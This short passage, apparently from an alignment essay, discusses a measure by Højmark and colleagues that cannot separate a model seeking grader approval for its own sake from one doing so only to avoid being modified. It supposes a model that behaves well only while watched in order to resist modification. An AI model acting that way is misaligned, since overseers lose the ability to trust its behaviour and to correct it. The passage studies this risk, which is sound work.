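Developers can limit what a model is able to do without settling which process counts as its values. But the answer sometimes affects predictions of the model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks a grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being modified. Both would side with the grader in every test described here, but the second would have no reason to continue once the grader could no longer affect it.
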